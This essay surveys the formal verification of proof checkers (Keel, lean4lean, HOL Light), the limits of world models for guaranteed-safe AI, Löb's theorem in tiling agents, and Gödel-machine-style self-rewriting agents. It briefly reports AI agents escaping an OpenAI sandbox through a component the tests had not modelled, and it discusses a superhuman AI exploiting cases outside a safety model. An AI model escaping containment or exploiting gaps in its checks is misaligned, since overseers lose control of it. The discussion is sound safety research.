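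In July Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it, each because of a different bug. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its developers had ported that part of the kernel's code. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes Lean's developers, who attribute the failure to the implementation and not to Lean's theory. Additional checkers reduce the risk, but by less than they would if their bugs were independent.

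### Verifying the checker

A checker is a program, so its developers can prove it sound. Keel replaces BCF's checker with one that has been proved sound and reads the same certificates.

They first wrote the checker as a function in Lean. A BCF certificate is meant to show that φ is impossible, where φ is the statement that a program takes a certain path and then fails a check. The soundness proof uses the invariant that every conclusion so far follows from φ. This invariant holds at the start, when there are no conclusions, and each of the checker's 50 rules preserves it. If the last conclusion is a contradiction, then φ implies a contradiction, so φ is impossible.

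One of the 50 rules applies algebraic identities from a table of 164 entries, each with its own proof. The team found one of the unsound rules when the proof failed for an identity copied from BCF. The table also makes Keel easy to extend. Adding 13 identities took 633 lines of Lean and no changes to the checker's functions.

The Linux kernel cannot run Lean code, so the second stage was a C version of about 6,600 lines. The team wrote it in a small subset of C that they had defined in Lean. They proved that the C version accepts a certificate only if the Lean function does, never triggers undefined behavior, and frees all the memory it allocates. The proof covers every result the kernel might return for a request, including a failure to allocate memory.

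The third stage was a proof that the time and memory Keel uses grow at most in proportion to the length of its input. Without such a limit, an attacker could stall the machine with a short certificate that takes extremely long to check. Keel enforces the limit with guards, which start with one budget for time and another for memory, subtract from them before any operation whose time or memory use depends on the input, and reject the certificate if either runs out. The proof therefore doesn't depend on how efficiently the checker stores its data. No certificate in the tests exhausted either budget.

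The proof for the C version takes 52,398 lines and the proof of the resource limits another 12,863. Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon helped to write them, and Lean checked them. In return, users no longer have to trust 5,000 lines of C, but they still have to trust several other things:

- the eBPF verifier, which writes φ;
- the formal definitions of fixed-width arithmetic, of the C subset, and of the Linux functions that Keel calls;
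- a 268-line program that turns the verified code into ordinary C text;
- the C compiler;
- Lean's own kernel and theory.

The Keel team reduced the risk in one of these definitions by proving that their C subset agrees with CompCert's definition of C. The dependence on the eBPF verifier is harder to remove. If the verifier writes the wrong φ, Keel will correctly check a proof of the wrong statement.

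Keel is also faster than BCF's checker, which it replaces. Inside the Linux kernel, it checked the certificates 1.3 times as fast overall. On the slowest 1.4 percent, it was twice as fast, with a median time of 55 microseconds against 110. Keel is faster mostly because it stores only one copy of each formula, so it can check whether two formulas are equal by comparing two numbers. BCF's checker has to compare them piece by piece. Keel's peak memory use is slightly higher, at 13 kilobytes for the median certificate against 10.

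### Why consistency is enough for safety

A consistent theory can prove false statements. For example, we can extend Peano arithmetic with the axiom "some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, this axiom is false, but the extended theory is still consistent because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot refute the axiom.

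Even this peculiar theory never certifies an unsafe program. Any violation happens after finitely many steps, so the theory can prove by calculation that it occurs. If the theory also proved the program safe, it would be inconsistent.

Termination certificates lack this protection. Consider a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic and stops when it finds one. The extended theory proves that this program stops, although it runs forever. No finite run of the program can refute that claim, so the theory can prove it and still be consistent. A host that relies on termination proofs therefore needs a theory that is sound for statements about termination, which is a stronger assumption than consistency.

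Kang and Kim argue that a proof of Safe(P) replaces one unproved Π₁ statement with a better one. A host that runs a hundred uncertified programs relies on a hundred separate statements, and its only evidence for each is the tests of that program. If all the programs have certificates in T, the host relies on the consistency of T for all of them. T cannot prove its own consistency, but mathematicians have studied the consistency of the standard theories for about a century, and any contradiction found in other work would also have counted against them.

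Every certificate relies on T, so a contradiction in T would invalidate them all at once. The programs would not become unsafe, and many of the proofs would probably still work in a weaker theory. The proof for Necula and Lee's packet filter, for instance, uses only a few facts about adding and comparing numbers.

This argument favours established theories over rules recently written for one verifier, which nobody has spent a century checking for contradictions. One can describe BCF's unsound rules as bugs in a checker for ordinary fixed-width arithmetic, but if the 50 rules that BCF applied count as a separate theory, that theory was inconsistent.

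### What the specification leaves out

The seL4 microkernel has been proved to follow a specification detailed enough to imply many properties that need not be stated separately. According to seL4, the specification rules out whole classes of common errors, such as memory leaks and buffer overflows. But seL4 also states that users may expect behaviour that the proved properties do not capture, and that some properties hold only for certain processors and configurations.

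Specifications can also contain mistakes. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) concerns libcrux, Cryspen's verified cryptographic library. It reports two bugs in the library's mathematical specification of ML-KEM, an encryption standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and a third in a correctness proof that the documentation describes as complete. Cryspen had written that nobody had found a bug in its verified code. The two companies were in a dispute at the time, and this is one side's account. But the report and Cryspen's claim could both be true of the ML-KEM code, because a program can match its specification exactly while the specification differs from the standard.

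A specification can also be right but cover only part of the program. Lean-zip, a compression library written in Lean, has a proof that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. *Who Watches the Watchers* reports that the library's code for reading ZIP archives had no theorems and used a size from the archive without checking it. The same investigation found a memory error in Lean's runtime, which every verified Lean program runs on. The paper compares these findings with a 2011 study of C compilers, which found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisations.

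Mathematicians face the same problem when they use proof assistants. In October 2026 OpenAI published about 720 manuscripts of proofs by an AI model, many with Lean versions. Lean can confirm that the formal statement in each file is a theorem, but Kang and Kim note that people still have to read the definitions to check whether it is the theorem the manuscript describes. They also note that the catalogue listed its formal versions as unchecked.

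### What the model leaves out

Anyone can find a mistaken definition in mathematics by reading the text, but with deployed software someone also has to check whether the model fits the machine. In Kang and Kim's account, this requires definitions that connect the model's symbols to the world, for instance by specifying which of the system's real channels count as inputs. These definitions are not premises of the safety proof, so the proof can be valid even if they are wrong. An attacker can keep probing the deployed system for behaviour that the model leaves out.

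The seL4 developers publish their assumptions. In the original paper, Klein and colleagues (2009) assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were all correct. An automatic tool has since removed the need to trust the compiler by proving that the compiled kernel matches the C code. The developers say this works at moderate optimisation levels.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives more detail on what remains:

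- About 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and for direct access to hardware, are correct.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it runs within its specified operating conditions.
- The kernel manages the caches and the TLB, a store of recent address translations, correctly.

The developers also make an assumption about direct memory access, which lets a network card write to memory without going through the processor.

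Further proof could remove some of these assumptions but not others. Given a model of the processor, the correctness of 340 lines of assembly is a mathematical statement that somebody could prove. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's proof for the xv6 kernel already covers its assembly code. But a proof about assembly code needs a more detailed model of the processor, and no proof can show that a particular chip conforms to that model. The seL4 developers rely on careful manual review for the parts of the system that the proofs do not cover.

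In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a sandbox that OpenAI had tested. They got out through a component that could do more than the tests assumed. Kang and Kim point out that a valid proof about the same model of the sandbox would not have prevented the escape.

### Certificates for AI systems

Two proposals would extend certification to AI systems and the equipment they control. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made the first in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). A year later they joined David Dalrymple and others in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which describes a general framework with three parts:

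- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

Proof-carrying code has the same three parts on a small scale. Necula and Lee's imaginary Alpha processor is the world model, their rules about readable and writable addresses are the specification, and the host's checker is the verifier. For an AI system, the world model may also have to include physical equipment and people. If the certificate establishes that harm is unlikely rather than impossible, the probability it gives is only as accurate as the probabilities in the world model.

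Since then, researchers have made clear progress on the software that such systems would run on. The verified xv6 kernel, the Lean version of CompCert and Keel all date from 2026. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* mentions that the Beneficial AI Foundation is funding a Lean proof for the software behind the messaging service Signal. None of these projects certifies the behaviour of an AI model.

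In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small experiment in which researchers trained a neural network to add numbers. An automatic tool then analyzed the network and wrote a Python program for the algorithm it had learned. The researchers translated the program into Dafny and proved that it adds all numbers correctly, including ones that were not in the training data. The proof covers only the extracted program, so to be certain of anything about the network, they would also need to prove that the two always give the same output. Otherwise they would have to run the program in place of the network, which is practical only if the program can do the whole job.

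### The dispute over modelling the world

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that formal verification will not give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Dickson objects mainly to the world model. A proof applies to symbols and rules, and he argues that no science supplies a complete set of rules for a physical system in its surroundings.

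Dickson's example is the computer that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. The result did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed. One analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave the other four-fifths.

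A second objection concerns both the model and the specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests certifying that a DNA synthesiser is unlikely to produce anything harmful. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus harms people would require simulating it in an entire human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Another critic's talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares the task to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. For misinformation, even the specification is unclear, because a genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people.

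Dickson also argues that nobody could collect the data to set up such a model. Researchers at Google spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. This is another objection to the model, and it would apply even if scientists knew all the relevant laws.

A commenter on Dickson's post replies that the proposals are for something narrower, such as a synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens. A much simpler model is enough for this specification, because checking an order against a list of forbidden sequences requires a model of the synthesiser but not of the human body. However, the guarantee does not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

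*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* suggests reducing that gap by having the synthesiser refuse any order that is not reasonably sure to be safe. Like any cautious verifier, it would reject some harmless orders. Somebody would also have to define "reasonably sure" without the biological model that Dickson considers out of reach.

The essay's main example is a car that provably does not cause accidents. Its specification comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules. A car that follows them may still be in a crash, but only if somebody else breaks the rules, a sensor fails or something extraordinary happens. The design has three layers: a verified operating-system kernel, sensors with known failure rates, and proved code that blocks any action the rules forbid. Because of this last layer, a neural network can do the driving.

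A proof that a car keeps a safe following distance would have to assume limits on reaction time and braking. As a simplified example, suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second. The car behind takes one second to react and then slows by at least 5 metres per second every second, so it needs at most 30 + 90 = 120 metres to stop. The car in front slows by at most 8 metres per second every second, so it needs at least 56 metres. A gap of 64 metres is therefore always enough. But if worn brakes slow the car behind by only 3 metres per second every second, it needs 180 metres to stop and a gap of 124. The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies to this car, which brakes more weakly than the model assumes.

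*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* accepts this limitation. It treats every guarantee about a physical system as conditional on a model, and uses ordinary engineering estimates of sensor failure rates. Dickson also agrees that formal methods can give guarantees about approximate models, but denies that these are strong guarantees about the world. The remaining disagreement is about how many important threats have a specification narrow enough to model and broad enough to be useful.

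Driving is a favourable case, because traffic law already assigns responsibility for most accidents and a car can affect its surroundings in only a few ways. The essay concedes that society would need new definitions of safety for AI systems that act on their own. It also concedes that its guarantees would not stop a strongly superhuman AI from finding unusual cases or exploiting unknown physics. An AI that did either would act outside the world model, where the proof does not apply.

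Dickson's last objection is that AI will not help much with building these models until it is too late. AI systems have become far better at finding proofs since 2024, but Dickson's case rests on the specification and the model, and a better prover improves neither. For this forecast to be wrong, AI would have to help people build accurate models of laboratories, roads or human bodies, and show that those models match the real ones.

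## Programs that must certify other programs

The kernel that checks Necula and Lee's packet filters is itself a program, and its users may want it certified too. Certifying the kernel is harder than certifying a filter, because the kernel runs any filter that has a valid proof, so it is safe only if the conclusions of those proofs are true.

### A loader and its certificate

A loader of this kind fits in three lines:

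```
1   wait for a program P and a string p
2   if p is not a proof of Safe(P) in T, go to 1
3   run P, and go to 1 if it stops
```

The loader commits a violation if a program that it runs commits one. Proving it safe involves two tasks. The first is to show that line 2 accepts only real proofs in T. T can usually do this, since the claim only concerns how a program compares lines of text with a fixed list of rules. The second is to show that Safe(P) is true whenever T proves it. If T is consistent, it cannot do this:

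1. If T contained a contradiction, it would prove every statement, including Safe(P) for the mistyped array program.
2. Somebody could then send the loader that program with its proof, and the loader would write to B[8].
3. T can follow this reasoning, so a proof in T that the loader is safe would also prove that T is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent T has no such proof.

The proof that the loader is safe lacks only the assumption that T is consistent, because a consistent theory certifies only safe programs. Extending T with the axiom "T is consistent" therefore gives a theory that certifies the loader, but this extended theory does not certify a loader that accepts proofs in the extended theory itself.

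A guard avoids the problem without requiring a stronger theory. If line 3 runs the guarded version of P, T can prove the loader safe whether or not T's theorems are true. If T is consistent, the guard never stops a program. This approach works only for policies that a guard can enforce.

### Verified proof checkers

Several teams have verified the checkers of real proof assistants. HOL Light, a prover for higher-order logic (HOL), has a kernel of about 400 lines of code. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, Harrison (2006) modelled the core of this kernel, without its rules for definitions, and verified the model in HOL Light itself.

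HOL cannot prove its own consistency, and the obstacle in this case is the size of a set. One of HOL's axioms states that a certain basic type is infinite. Without this axiom, every type can stand for a finite set, and a single infinite set has room for all of them. With it, a model must contain the whole numbers, all sets of whole numbers, all sets of those sets, and so on. HOL cannot prove that any set is large enough. Harrison therefore proved two similar results:

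- HOL with an added axiom, that a large enough set exists, proves that HOL is consistent.
- Ordinary HOL proves that HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent.

Standard set theory proves the added axiom, so few mathematicians would object to it. Harrison also argues that either result covers the errors that matter in practice. Almost all implementation bugs in HOL provers had involved renaming variables, and these bugs lead to contradictions with or without the axiom of infinity.

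A bug in HOL Light might still have made it accept a false proof of its own correctness. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) raises this danger for all verifiers that verify themselves. Harrison considers it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere would show up in this one proof. Isabelle/HOL, a prover with a different internal design, can also recheck HOL Light's proofs.

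*HOL with Definitions* (Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, 2014) added the rules for definitions and proved that a working implementation follows the logic. *Candle* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues, 2022) extended the guarantee to a complete prover of the same name, a clone of HOL Light. The theorem, proved in the related prover HOL4, states that every fact exported by Candle's machine code is valid in higher-order logic. The underlying soundness proof assumes that some type in HOL4 is large enough to serve as a universe of sets, an assumption that HOL4 cannot prove.

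The checkers for Rocq and Lean raise a further difficulty, because they may have to run programs to decide whether two types are equal. MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, is a checker for Rocq verified in Rocq. According to *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), MetaRocq's soundness proof assumes that this evaluation always finishes. MetaRocq's developers also took as an axiom that Rocq's termination check for recursive functions works, although bugs in that check had previously made Rocq unsound.

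Carneiro's lean4lean is a checker for Lean written in Lean. It took 59 minutes to check Lean's main mathematics library, compared with 45 minutes for the official kernel. Lean's evaluation does not always finish, even in theory, so lean4lean stops after 1,000 nested calls of certain kinds. This limit was high enough to check the whole library.

In 2024 the proof that lean4lean is correct was far from complete. Carneiro's earlier work had claimed to prove that every expression in Lean has essentially one type, but a supporting lemma turned out to be wrong. The claim is now a conjecture, and the correctness proof needs some form of it. Separately, Carneiro had proved an earlier version of Lean's theory consistent by assuming ZFC and any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist.

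Carneiro closely copied the structure of the official kernel so that a proof about lean4lean would also be evidence about the kernel. But this means lean4lean can share the kernel's bugs, as it did with the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

### Löb's theorem

For the loader, the single assumption that T is consistent was enough, because Safe(P) is a Π₁ statement. For an arbitrary statement φ, one would need T to prove

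*if φ has a proof in T, then φ.*

Logicians call this a reflection principle. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, says that T proves the reflection principle for φ only if T already proves φ. It follows from Gödel's second theorem:

1. Suppose that T proves the reflection principle for φ but does not prove φ.
2. Let U be T with the added axiom "not φ". U is consistent, because T does not prove φ.
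3. U proves "not φ", so by the reflection principle it also proves that φ has no proof in T.
4. "φ has no proof in T" is equivalent to "U is consistent", and U can prove this equivalence.
5. U therefore proves its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's second theorem.

If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. More surprisingly, T cannot prove the reflection principle even for a true statement unless it can prove the statement itself.

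### Approving a successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff applied this to programs that replace themselves. They asked when an agent, a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, would approve building a very similar agent. "Tiling" refers to the way a sequence of such approvals repeats, like a pattern of tiles.

Suppose that agent A takes an action b only if it has a proof in T that b achieves the goal G. It considers handing over to a successor, A′, which is faster but follows the same rule. For A, handing over is also an action, so A needs a proof in T that it achieves G. The natural argument is:

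1. A′ takes an action b only if it has found a proof in T of "b achieves G".
2. So whatever A′ does, "b achieves G" has a proof in T.
3. So whatever A′ does, b achieves G.
4. So handing over to A′ achieves G.

T can prove steps 1 and 2 from the code of A′. Step 3 fails because it uses the reflection principle for "b achieves G", which, by Löb's theorem, T can prove only for actions it already proves successful. A does not know which action A′ will take, and it would gain little from a faster successor if it had to find every proof in advance.

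*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains why approving another agent is harder than approving a single action. An agent that approves another has to vouch for every judgement the other might make. But it cannot vouch even for its own present reasoning, so it would have the same trouble approving an exact copy of itself.

### Weaker and stronger theories

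One response is to give each successor a weaker theory. In a sequence of theories starting with T₀, each theory Tₙ₊₁ is Tₙ plus the axiom "Tₙ is consistent". If the goal is only to avoid violations, an agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, and so on down to the agent that uses T₀, where the approvals stop. *Paradoxes of rational agency* reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify the next and none falls below a chosen strength.

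Another response uses stronger axioms to justify all the replacements together. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented this in HOL4. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with a new version, including a new replacement mechanism. They define two statements:

- Safe(t, v) means that version v, and any later versions that it permits, behave safely for t updates.
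- LCA(t) means, roughly, that there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before.

The system installs v only if it receives a proof in HOL of "for every t, LCA(t) implies Safe(t, v)". From this proof, Fallenstein and Kumar's reflection principle yields "for every t, LCA(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v)", so trusting the proof requires assuming one extra cardinal.

Suppose that the original system is safe before any update, and assume LCA(t + 1). The reflection principle gives Safe(t, v) for whichever version v the system installs first, so the original system is safe for t + 1 updates. This argument uses one more cardinal than v's proof does, but v has one fewer update left to cover. These differences cancel, so the developers of v can use the same argument about the next version without moving to a weaker logic.

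The drawback is having to assume that LCA(t) holds for every t. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove this. Fallenstein and Kumar note that LCA(t) does hold for every t in a model built from a Mahlo cardinal, whose existence is a much stronger assumption but one that set theorists often make.

The method also restricts the goal, because Safe(t, v) covers a fixed number of updates at a time. The forum discussion *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* describes a similar restriction in a related technique, which requires dividing the safety requirement into single time steps. Extended versions can express some goals of the form "do this eventually", but others remain difficult. For example, an agent that must press a button someday may reason that its successor will do it, and if every successor reasons the same way, no agent ever presses the button.

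Fallenstein and Kumar's work automates the reflection principle but does not include a verified self-replacing system. MIRI, where Fallenstein worked, reports in *New paper* (2015) that the main practical difficulty came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets a single symbol such as "=" apply to many types. Earlier theory had not made this difficulty obvious. Fallenstein and Kumar next aimed to build toy models of agents in HOL.

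### Restricting what a successor may change

The operating system needs much less proof if every version must keep the same replacement mechanism. It requires a proof that the new version is safe until the next replacement, and checks that the text of the two mechanisms matches. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that the system's developers only have to establish once that the proof checker works and that its logic proves true conclusions. However, no update can improve the checker.

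The theorem prover Milawa can replace its checker if it is given a proof that everything provable with the new checker was already provable with the old one. This condition does not involve truth, so Löb's theorem does not rule out such a proof. A new checker can accept shorter proofs but cannot make new theorems provable. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest a version for HOL that would instead require a proof that the new checker's conclusions are true, but they did not build it.

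An agent can also refuse to delegate and require a separate proof for each action. If A′ provides a proof that b achieves G, A can check the proof and follow its steps to reach the conclusion in T, without assuming that provable statements are true. But A must keep running, and A′ must wait for approval before each action. A host for proof-carrying code treats the programs it receives this way, which is practical when checking a proof takes much less time than finding one.

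Other researchers have changed how the agent reasons. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they allow self-referential sentences, and presents two logics that avoid this. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport study agents that maximise expected utility. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch conditions under which such agents would preserve their own properties. Such an agent can approve a successor without first proving that it will succeed.

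### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), which predates this debate, describes the best-known design for a program that rewrites itself based on proofs. One part of the program interacts with its environment, and the other searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the program's initial code, known facts about its environment, and a utility function that measures success, such as the total reward expected over the machine's lifetime.

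The searcher tries out short programs that write proofs one step at a time. They can only add axioms, apply inference rules to earlier lines, or record the current contents of the machine's memory as a fact. They may also propose a piece of code, called switchprog, that would rewrite the machine. The machine runs switchprog only after the searcher has proved a "target theorem" of the form

*u(switch at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁),*

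where u is the utility function. The rewrite may replace anything in the software, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber argues that such a rewrite is the best available choice, not just an improvement. If the machine does not switch, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. The right-hand side includes the value of that possibility, so the theorem is true only if switching now is better than waiting. Some target theorems should be easy to prove. For example, doubling the speed of part of the searcher is almost certainly worth the moment the change takes, and a proof of this need not calculate either utility exactly.

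The machine must ignore every improvement that it cannot prove useful from its axioms, and Schmidhuber notes that for some environments and utility functions it can never prove a target theorem. Rewrites that keep a proof searcher are likely to be hard to prove useful, because their value depends on what the new searcher will later accept. By Löb's theorem, the axioms do not in general imply the statement "if the axioms prove that a rewrite is useful, then it is useful."

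Schmidhuber is not worried by these limits because, he argues, people are hardly better off when there is no proof that a rewrite is useful. This underrates people, who can adopt a stronger theory or try the change and see what happens.

The axioms may also lead the machine to accept bad rewrites. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent, and consistent axioms can still imply that an endless search will finish. A machine with such axioms could prove that waiting for the result is worthwhile. If its axioms about the environment are wrong, a recorded observation may contradict them. Every target theorem would then have a proof, so the machine might accept any rewrite.

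Time is a more immediate limit. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs, giving more to shorter ones. Its total running time exceeds that of the best such program by at most a constant factor, but for a program of ten instructions, each chosen from 16 possibilities, that factor is about a trillion.

### Tests in place of proofs

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that nobody had a feasible implementation of the Gödel machine until powerful language models could act as agents. The systems that followed kept the self-rewriting program but gave up the proof. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), the program is a coding agent that modifies its own code. The system keeps an archive of agents, repeatedly selects some as parents, and has each parent produce a modified version. It tests these versions instead of proving the target theorem.

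The archive lets the system return to an older agent if a promising line of changes fails. The rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents are fixed, much like the replacement mechanism in Fallenstein and Kumar's example. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure based on clades, where a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants. The measure is meant to approximate the Gödel machine's ideal of judging a change by all the later changes it leads to. Proving a target theorem would settle whether a change is good by that standard, but the descendants produced so far are only a sample of those later changes.

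A good test score cannot establish safety, because the program may still perform poorly on other tasks or after further rewrites. However, testing can find improvements that have no proof in any theory the designers would think to use, and it does not require axioms about the environment.

Errors also accumulate when a system tests many changes. If 100 useless rewrites each have an independent 1 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 63 percent. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) address this in *Statistical Gödel Machines* by limiting the risk over the whole sequence of rewrites. For instance, allowing each of the 100 rewrites a 0.01 percent chance would keep the total risk to at most 1 percent. Their system also separates the process that proposes a change from the one that confirms it.

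A rewrite then needs a statistical certificate that it improves a specified objective. Stricter limits let fewer bad rewrites through, but they also reject more real improvements or require more testing. Wu, Yin and colleagues state that the guarantee is weaker than a proof. The guarantee also covers only the chosen objective, so a rewrite that raises the average score but causes a rare violation could still pass.
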